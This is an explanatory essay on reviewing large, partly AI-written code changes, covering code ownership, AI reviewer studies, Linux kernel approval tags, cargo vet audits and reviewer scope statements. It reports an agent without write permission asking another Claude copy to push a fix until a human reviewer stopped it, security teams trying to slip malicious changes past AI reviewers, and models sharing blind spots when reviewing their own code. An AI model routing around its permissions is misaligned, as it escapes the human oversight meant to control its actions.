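GitHub can bring in specialists automatically. A project's CODEOWNERS file lists files and folders, with the people or teams responsible for each. When a pull request changes one of those files, GitHub asks the owners for a review, and the project can block the merge until an owner approves. In our 12,000-line example, the security team could own the permissions and the people who manage the training data could own the filter.

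Code ownership assigns reviewers by the code's location, but a privacy problem can turn up in any folder. An organization can therefore also require a privacy or security specialist to approve every change that handles personal data. A person or program then has to identify those changes.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes rules for recognizing risky changes at a bank where AI agents write code. For a change to the loan approval threshold, a human must approve the plan before the agent writes anything and the result before the bank uses it. For a change to the money-transfer screen in the bank's app, a human approves only the result. A new field in an internal log needs no human approval, but software monitors what happens afterward. The bank records who gave each human approval. If the program that sorts the changes can't classify one with confidence, it applies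 the strictest treatment.

Kang has not tested the rules on a real bank's code. The rules would also work poorly for the log folder in our example, where the filter saves private documents. They allow a change to a purely internal system without human approval, even if it involves personal data, unless it is linked to a regulated function or the program is unsure how to classify it.

Anthropic sorts its own code by risk, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. Several AI agents review each pull request, and people review "regulated or truly critical code". In some codebases, a human has to approve every change. In others, Claude can approve and merge changes, and people check a sample of its approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments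 for a human to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

Clinton does not report how often those attempts succeed, but he says the current automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai website.

He gives one example of a required human approval that mattered. An agent that investigated faults had no permission to change code, so it asked another copy of Claude, which had permission, to push a fix. The request reached a human reviewer, who stopped it. She did not need to be better than Claude at finding bugs, because the fix could not go in without her approval.

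How closely a person has to read also depends on the stakes. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five software practitioners. One, a software architect, said that people may not need to understand the individual lines of a short-lived prototype. For a database migration, which moves stored data into a new structure, he wanted someone to understand every statement.

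### Ten empty cells

Suppose the team in our example assigns a code owner, a security engineer, a training-data specialist and an AI reviewer to the 12,000-line change, and uses machine comparisons to check the generated files and the renaming. The table shows who or what checks each part for three kinds of problem.

| Part of the change | Does it do what the author intended? | Could it expose private data? | Could it distort what the model learns? |
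| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated files | Machine comparison | Nobody | Nobody |
| Renaming | Machine comparison | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tests | Code owner, AI reviewer | Nobody | Data specialist |
| New filter logic | Code owner, AI reviewer | Nobody | Data specialist |
| Access permissions | AI reviewer | Security engineer | Nobody |
| How the parts work together | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

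Ten of the 18 cells are empty, although a person or a machine has checked every line. Some of the gaps are probably harmless, since renaming a variable is unlikely to expose medical records. Others are more serious. For example, the data specialist never looks at the permissions, and a wrong permission could let an outsider alter the training data.

The leak through the log folder falls into two of the gaps. The security engineer sees that contractors can read the logs, but nobody has asked her to check what the filter puts there. The team could give her the whole column instead of one cell, so that she checks the whole change for anything that exposes private data. Reading the 560 lines of filter logic would take her about 84 minutes at 400 lines an hour. She could instead ask its author what the filter saves and where, which would take a minute but depends on the answer being correct.

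### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI reviewers are better at some kinds of problem than others, so a team can treat them as specialists too. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT, partly by having people insert bugs into the code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

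Current AI reviewers can examine a whole codebase and run programs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they find bugs in 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half it came to light afterward. The AI reviewers did not know that each change contained a bug. They succeeded if one of their five most important comments identified it.

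Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Reviewing each change cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The model's average across the two groups of bugs was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the review software they used to run the models, but this possible conflict of interest is less of a concern for the comparison between models.

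The AI reviewers did better on severe bugs and on bugs visible in the diff. They did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed code with tests and settings, and on bug fixes. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from two private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find. Human reviewers were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

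The typical change in the open-source set had only 189 changed lines, so these detection rates are probably too high for a 12,000-line change.

The test also did not measure false reports. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them described the known bug, so the others may have been right, wrong or trivial. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores 18 tools on the share of their comments that are correct (precision) and the share of the problems they find (recall). A tool can raise its precision by commenting rarely, or its recall by commenting on everything, so the ranking depends on how the two measures are weighted.

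Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its own tool's findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because a busy engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it. A general-purpose chatbot did much worse in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026). When ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests, it repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions for improving the code's quality, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

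### Do people with an AI reviewer find more?

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their open-source set. People alone caught 50%, but only because the researchers built the set from equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed. The more useful result is that people and Opus 5 each found bugs the other missed.

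The 82.1% also holds only if people would find the same bugs with the AI's comments in front of them. They may instead check only the code that the comments mention. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they neither saved time nor felt more confident. The result might be different with a reviewer as good as Opus 5, but newer models' higher detection rates do not by themselves show that people using them find more bugs.

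In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one AI tool that presented its review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to start with the AI's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But reading the AI's comments first gives them the most chance to influence the reviewer. A reviewer who wants an independent view can read the risky lines before opening the comments.

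Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Reviews that an AI agent started, or that involved several agents, were often faster than reviews by humans alone. But most combinations of human and AI reviewers had more warning signs of poor review, such as an author relying on the same reviewer for at least half of their pull requests. Part of this difference may arise because projects often used agents for larger changes, and the researchers counted any change of more than 500 lines as a warning sign. They did not count missed defects.

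### Reviewers who miss the same things

Suppose two reviewers each miss half of all defects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss half of a half, or 25%. But suppose 20% of defects are invisible to both of them, perhaps because neither knows that MD5 is weak. Each still misses 50 defects in 100, which are the 20 invisible ones and 30 of the other 80. Each therefore misses 37.5% of the visible defects, and together they miss

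0.20 + 0.80 × 0.375² ≈ 0.31,

or about 31% of all defects. Adding similar reviewers never brings this below 20%.

| Similar reviewers | Defects they all miss, if mistakes are independent | Defects they all miss, if 20% are invisible to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% |

A third similar reviewer lowers the share of defects missed from 31% to 24%. If the team instead asks a specialist who notices half of the invisible defects but nothing else, the share falls to 21%. On her own she would find only 10 defects in 100, compared with 50 for the third similar reviewer, but she adds more because the first two reviewers would have missed all 10.

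The results for Opus 5 suggest that human and AI reviewers find some of the same bugs hard to catch. Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but 36% of those they had missed. If their mistakes were independent, the two rates would be about the same. Some of the gap may come from the method, because tracing a later bug back to the change that caused it is error-prone. The test also includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot measure how many bugs nobody notices.

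Reviewers can miss the same problem because they read the same misleading text. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers trusted an inaccurate description or code comment.

The danger is greater when the same model writes and reviews the code. Clinton says Anthropic's review agents "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a narrow task and its own context. This separation can stop one agent from repeating another's reasoning, but copies of one model still have the same gaps in what they learned. Clinton gives no data to support his claim. Separate copies of Claude reviewed the Bun rewrite and missed the `debug_assert!` fault.

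Yang and colleagues do not report whether models miss more defects in their own code than in code by others. A team could test this by planting the same defects in changes written by two models and having each model review both sets.

In the same study, using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Instructing one agent to explore more widely improved it by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%. This fits the results of Braz and colleagues, whose human reviewers did much better when their instructions were changed.

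### When everyone thinks someone else is checking

Having specialists can also make other reviewers less careful. Three people in the experiment by Braz and colleagues said that noticing the MD5 flaw had not been their responsibility. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each person may feel less obliged to deal with a problem when more people could do so. The three participants gave this explanation after learning what they had missed, so they may partly have been making excuses. But a reviewer at a company with a security team could reasonably make the same assumption, which would be dangerous if that team looked only at the permission lines.

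Under GitHub's ownership rule, approval from any one of a file's owners is enough, so if ten people own a file, each may leave the careful reading to the others. Owners may also rely on an AI reviewer. Anthropic says its Code Review tool will not approve pull requests because that is "still a human call", but the human may approve because the tool found nothing, even if the change has a kind of flaw the tool tends to miss.

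*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that one person, the "Review Responsible", decide whether an AI's review is enough, considering how critical or complex the change is. That person can also call in human reviewers. For a large change, the same person could be responsible for the gaps between specialists. Before the merge, she would go through the table and, for each empty cell, either find a reviewer or accept the risk in her own name.

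She does not need to be an expert in security or training data, but she has to know whom to ask. She also needs the authority to delay the merge, or she may be blamed for something she could not control, like the people in Elish's examples. In our example, she might have the security engineer read the filter before the merge, and record that nobody has checked the generated files for private data.

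## How can an approval state what was examined?

If nobody has checked the generated files for private data, the approval is the natural place to record that. On GitHub, a reviewer can add a comment to her approval, but the comment is optional and doesn't change what the approval permits. Some projects and professions instead use several kinds of approval, each with a narrower meaning. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have one of the oldest such systems.

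### Four tags in the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers email one another proposed changes, called patches. People record their part in a patch by adding a tag, a line with their name, to its description. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines four common tags roughly as follows.

| Tag | What the person states | What the tag leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed-off-by | I helped write this patch or passed it on, and had the right to | Whether anyone has reviewed it |
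| Acked-by | I accept this patch, or the part that concerns me | How closely I read it |
| Reviewed-by | I did a technical review and think the patch belongs in the kernel | Whether the patch works |
| Tested-by | I tested the patch in some environment | What the tests covered |

Someone who adds a Signed-off-by line to a patch agrees to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short legal text reproduced in the documentation for Gerrit, a code-review tool. The certificate concerns the right to submit the code under an open-source license, so the line is not evidence of review, despite its name. Everyone who passes a patch along toward the main Linux kernel adds another sign-off, so a long list of them shows the route the patch took but doesn't indicate its quality.

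Reviewed-by is the strongest of the four as evidence of judgment. The reviewer states that she carried out a technical review, told the author about any concerns and was satisfied with the answers, and that the patch is worthwhile and has no known problems that would be reasons to leave it out. Unless she says otherwise, she doesn't guarantee that the patch "will achieve its stated purpose or function properly in any given situation". The reviewer of our data filter could therefore add the tag in good faith even if the filter turned out to keep the wrong documents, provided she had done the review.

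Kernel developers occasionally used the tag before they had agreed on its meaning. In *RFC*, a message asking other developers for comments, Corbet (2007) noted that they had not yet discussed what the tag meant and proposed a first version of the statement.

Acked-by has needed more explanation. When the person in charge of one part of the kernel acknowledges a patch that affects several parts, readers usually take her to mean only her own. If they are unsure, they have to search the mailing list for what she wrote. Ojeda (2025), in *[PATCH 1/3] docs*, proposed letting people explain themselves on the same line, with a suffix such as "# As primary user". Under a companion edit, *[PATCH 2/3] docs*, an Acked-by can come from a maintainer who read the patch less thoroughly than a Reviewed-by would require, or from a user who did no technical review but likes the feature. The change log of the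 Linux kernel documentation shows both edits in January 2025. The security engineer in our example could write "Acked-by" followed by her name and "# Access permissions only".

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by tag and requires the person who submits their code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that this policy shipped with Linux 7.0. The documentation for that version also has an Assisted-by tag for naming the AI tool and model. An AI assistant that fixes a bug but cannot build or test the fix must say so, because maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes. Human reviewers have no similar duty to list what they did not examine.

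### Approving part of a change

According to the blog gu-log's (2026) summary of Google's public guide, human reviewers who looked at only certain files, or at one aspect of a change, should say so. Under the guide, they should usually read every line of human-written code assigned to them, though they can treat generated files and large data structures differently.

Google also divides the approval of every internal change into three parts, according to its book on engineering practice. A colleague judges whether the code is correct and understandable, an owner agrees that it belongs in that part of the codebase, and someone confirms that it follows the style for its programming language. One person can give all three approvals. For a large change made by an automatic refactoring tool that people trust completely, Google asks the reviewer only to confirm that the team wants the change.

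Chromium allows approvals that involve even less review. When a change affects a folder and the larger folder that contains it, the owner of the larger one can rely on the more specific owner's review and "simply stamp-approve" the change. This is sensible, because the second owner would add little by reading the same code. But unless she adds a comment, her approval looks the same as that of the person who read everything, so anyone who later sees two approvals may think that two people examined the code.

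### Audits with a named question

Mozilla's tool Cargo vet stores such distinctions in a form that software can check. Rust programs usually include many packages, called crates, that strangers wrote. Cargo vet looks for a record that somebody has audited each crate against a named criterion, and its check fails if a record is missing.

Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two criteria for auditing Rust crates. A crate is "safe-to-run" if people can run it on their own machines without surprises, such as it reading sensitive files or mining cryptocurrency. It is "safe-to-deploy" if it will not introduce a serious security vulnerability into software that handles input from untrusted sources. For the second criterion, the auditor has to read enough to reason fully about the crate's `unsafe` blocks, which Rust's compiler cannot verify, and its use of powerful features such as file access,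 but she does not have to review all of its logic. A crate that sorts numbers in the wrong order could pass, because the criterion concerns security and not correctness.

To record an audit in cargo vet, the auditor types "yes" to a statement about what they audited. The example in Mozilla's *Performing Audits* begins, "I, Alice, certify that I have audited version 1.3 of baz". Clicking "Approve" on GitHub requires no such statement. Alice's entry covers only version 1.3, and LWN's *Vetting the cargo* stresses this limit. Auditors can also record that a crate fails a criterion. Mozilla's *Recording Audits* includes a sample entry that rejects every version of a malicious crate. Cargo vet enforces a rejection even if a project has exempted the crate from auditing.

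Projects can add their own criteria and restrict who may certify them. In Fuchsia, an operating system from Google, any trusted developer can certify the two standard criteria. But if a crate contains `unsafe` code, only a designated group of specialists can rate the risk from that code. The record then shows that someone qualified assessed the risk, which a general approval doesn't show.

Auditors can certify the difference between two versions, which Mozilla's *Audit Entries* calls a delta, instead of auditing each new version from scratch. To do so, they must know that the new version still meets the criterion, not just that the difference contains no obvious violation, and this may require reading some of the old code.

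Suppose the filter in our example already saves rejected documents in the log folder, and a new one-line change lets contractors read that folder. The line looks harmless on its own. To certify it by Mozilla's standard, the reviewer would have to find out what the folder contains, and she would then discover the leak.

Even a two-sentence note can show which danger an auditor considered and how they checked for it. In a copy of cargo vet's own records on Rust Digger, a site about Rust crates, one auditor wrote that a crate's `unsafe` blocks skip a safety check when copying data. The auditor had verified by hand that the copying always stays within bounds. The crate also had some `debug_assert!` checks for this, but release builds leave those out, as Bun's developers learned.

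### How auditors describe what they don't know

Financial auditors have a more developed vocabulary for how much they vouch for. In a full audit, they aim for reasonable assurance, which international auditing standards define as a high but not absolute level of assurance. They then give an opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a lighter engagement, called a review, they mainly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. This supports only limited assurance, so they report that nothing has come to their attention to make them believe the accounts are materially wrong.

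If a code reviewer reads the description, asks the author some questions and notices nothing odd, she can honestly report "I noticed nothing wrong". GitHub records her review as "Approved", the same label it would use after a week of careful reading.

Auditors also have ways to report missing evidence. If an auditor could not visit one warehouse whose contents matter to the accounts, she can give a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of that gap. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole, she issues a disclaimer of opinion, stating that she does not express an opinion on them. A disclaimer doesn't accuse the company of anything, whereas an adverse opinion does and requires evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong.

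On GitHub, the closest thing to an auditor's disclaimer is a review that only comments, without approving or requesting changes. If the project requires an approval and nobody else is available, a comment leaves the change stuck, so the reviewer may click "Approve" even though she can't tell whether the change is sound. Auditors face similar pressure from clients, but they only give an opinion, and someone else, such as a bank considering a loan to the company, makes the decision. A code reviewer's approval both gives an opinion and lets the change in.

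### Which version did the reviewer approve?

An auditor's report covers a company's accounts for a particular period, whereas an approval on GitHub is attached to a pull request that the author can keep changing.

Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied how often authors add commits after approval in pull requests from five large software projects. The review contained no comments in 64.7% of the pull requests. The researchers examined reviews by hand and judged superficial review to be 3.5 times as common among those without comments. Pull requests without comments, where the approval came with the least explanation, also tended to have more commits added after approval.

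The late commits may have been harmless corrections of spelling or formatting. Gön and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often teams reopened the issues the pull requests were meant to fix. This is mild evidence that silent approvals did no serious harm in these projects, but a team reopens an issue only if somebody notices that the problem persists, and people may approve without comment mainly when a change is simple.

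One remedy is the GitHub setting that cancels an approval when someone adds a commit. This can be annoying because, as a developer notes in *on commenting and approving pull requests*, it removes an approval even when the new commit does exactly what the reviewer suggested. If she often has to approve again, she may start doing so without looking at what changed. A version-to-version approval like cargo vet's would suit this situation better. She could confirm that she has read the new lines and that her earlier conclusions still hold, without implying that she reread everything.

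In the Linux kernel, patch authors decide whether earlier approvals still apply to a new version. They copy the existing tags into it, but should remove the Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags if the patch has changed substantially, and should usually mention the removal in the notes. Maintainers sometimes also alter a patch before passing it on. The older kernel text in Gerrit's documentation describes it as very impolite to change someone's code and "make him endorse your bugs". It recommends adding a line between the two sign-offs explaining the maintainer's change, so that readers can tell which version each person signed off on.

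A reviewer can identify a version of the code exactly by its hash, a string of characters that Git (the version-control program GitHub is built on) computes from the code's contents and history. Changing a single character of the code produces a different hash. If the reviewer includes the hash in her statement and signs the statement with a private cryptographic key, anyone can later check that the key's holder signed that statement about that version. The signature can't show that she read the code. It also covers only the branch she reviewed, and the merged code may also include changes that other people merged in the meantime. Her statement should therefore name both the version she read and the version of the shared code she compared it with.

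### When the shipped files differ

A signed approval of the exact source code may not cover the files people install. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, and found a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected computers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had put it in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 after spending more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust.

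The backdoor's harmful code was hidden in the shared repository, inside files that looked like data for testing compression. The instruction that started unpacking it was in a version of a build script that was not in the repository but was in the release archive, the bundle of files from which Linux distributors build the program. A reviewer who read every line of source code in the repository would have seen nothing that activated the test files, and few people would think to inspect compressed test data.

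Mozilla warns cargo vet's users that a crate's code on GitHub isn't guaranteed to match the package that other programs download, so cargo vet shows auditors the published package. Another safeguard is a reproducible build, in which several people independently build the program from the approved source and compare the results with the published files. This would expose a program built from altered source, but not harmful code already in the source when the reviewer approved it. An approval should therefore make clear whether it covers the source code, the release files or both.

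### A scope statement for the 12,000 lines

In her hour with the 12,000-line change, our reviewer could read all 40 lines of access permissions and 360 of the 560 lines of filter logic. A scope statement for that hour might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Exact version | Source code at commit 7c41e9a, compared with the shared code at 2b9f036. Does not cover release files. |
| Parts read | All 40 lines of access permissions and the first 360 lines of filter logic |
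| Method | Read line by line for an hour, before opening the AI reviewer's comments. Did not run the code. |
| Questions asked | Does each comparison keep the right documents? Can any new account alter the training data? |
| Relied on but not checked | The test results, the machine comparisons of the renaming and generated files, and the author's statement that a high score means spam |
| Not examined | The last 200 lines of filter logic, including what the filter saves; the tests; the renaming script and the generator; how the filter and permissions work together |
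| Conditions | The data specialist reads the last 200 filter lines before the merge. Any later change to the filter or permissions needs a new approval. |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The head of the training-data team, who can delay the training run |

A colleague can see from the statement what the reviewer's judgment depends on, whereas the word "Approved" would not let her tell this hour from one spent scrolling through renamed variables. For instance, if the author is wrong about the score, every comparison the reviewer accepted may be the wrong way round. A security engineer might also notice that nobody has examined what the filter saves and ask where the rejected documents go, and the team could then discover the leak through the log folder.

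The statement doesn't make the code safer by itself, but its condition requires the data specialist to review the other 200 risky lines. If the specialist is as good at noticing defects as the reviewer, this lowers the chance of a serious defect from 12.7% to 8.5%, as calculated earlier.

The statement would also help people who look at the decision much later. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that had no comments, all from popular Python projects. The projects merged many of them even though automated tools found that they made the code more complex and added quality problems. The researchers could not explain these decisions because nobody had written down a reason. The reviewers may have had good reasons, such as an urgent fix or a plan to tidy the code later.

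### Would reviewers just fill in the form?

Some reviewers would probably paste the same text into every statement, much as Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits without checking them. Audit reports also became so standardized that regulators in several countries now require auditors to describe the most difficult matters in each company's audit. Researchers disagree about whether the British version of this rule improved the accounts.

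In cargo vet's example of a certification, the reviewer finishes by typing "yes", which soon takes no thought. Projects can also avoid the audits. Mozilla's documentation includes a single command that adds as many exemptions as a project needs to pass the check, though Mozilla cautions that frequent exemptions make the tool less valuable. But the project's files label exemptions as exemptions, so anyone can count them, unlike approvals that people gave without reading.

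Software can easily fill in some of the fields, such as the commit hashes and test results. Reviewable, a tool for reviewing pull requests, shows who has marked each file as reviewed. But under certain conditions users can mark all files at once, so a mark may not mean that anyone read the file. The questions the reviewer asked are harder to fake because they have to fit the change, although an AI system could write plausible ones in seconds. The team can check a few statements by asking reviewers to explain something in a part they claim to have read.

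A reviewer could also use the statement to avoid blame, by listing everything difficult as unexamined. The last two fields matter here because each gap has to become either a condition for somebody to meet or a risk that a named person with authority accepts. If the reviewer excluded lines the team had asked her to read, the statement shows that she did not do her job. If her manager gave her an hour for 12,000 lines, the statement shows that too, and the manager can no longer point to her approval as proof that someone checked everything. Some protection from blame is reasonable, because a reviewer should not have to answer for code she openly said she had not read.

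The objection that statements slow work down is strongest for small changes, because five minutes of writing would probably take longer than reading a typical change at Google. For a change that small, "Read every line, did not run it" is enough. On the 12,000-line change, five minutes of writing adds little to an hour of reading, and the statement may save the next reviewer from reading the same 400 lines. Cargo vet is designed to reduce this kind of repeated reading. In one of Mozilla's examples, importing another organization's audits reduces the reading from 2,033 lines to 17.

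### Do the statements change decisions?

A reviewer's statement of what she examined affects the merge only if a person or program checks it. On GitHub, a reviewer can write "I only looked at the permissions" and click "Approve", and the software will let the change merge just as if she had read it all. Cargo vet checks its audit records automatically. If a crate has only a "safe-to-run" audit and the project requires "safe-to-deploy", the check fails. A team could do the same for large changes by blocking the merge until someone has either read each part or accepted the risk of leaving it unread.

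The effect of the kernel's tags depends on people's judgment. According to the kernel's documentation, a Reviewed-by tag from someone known for thorough reviews normally makes a patch more likely to be accepted. This is the developers' own description of their behavior, and they give no figures.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed such a requirement for training AI models. A training run could continue only after someone had set out a structured argument that it was safe. This would tie the argument to a decision, but the requirement's value would depend on whether anyone stopped a run because the argument was weak.

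No published experiment appears to have tested whether writing a scope statement helps reviewers find more defects, or whether reading one changes a team's decisions. In the related experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling people to look for security problems made them far more likely to notice the planted flaws, so requiring reviewers to name a question before they read the change might help. But adding a checklist made no significant difference, which suggests that a longer form would not help.

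Doğan summarizes two studies of real projects. In one, by McIntosh and colleagues, changes with little participation in review were more likely to have defects after release. In the other, of 3,126 GitHub projects, more thorough review coverage and participation were associated with fewer later problems. Both studies compared how much reviewing took place, so they don't show that describing the same reviewing better would have helped. Projects that review more may also be more careful in other ways.

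A team could test whether scope statements help by planting defects in large changes and asking a random half of its reviewers to write the statements. It could then compare how many defects each half finds, and count how many the statement writers miss in lines they list as read. Other colleagues could decide whether to merge the same changes, with half of them shown the statements and half shown only "Approved". If both groups of colleagues merged the same flawed changes, the statements would have made the record more accurate without improving the decisions.
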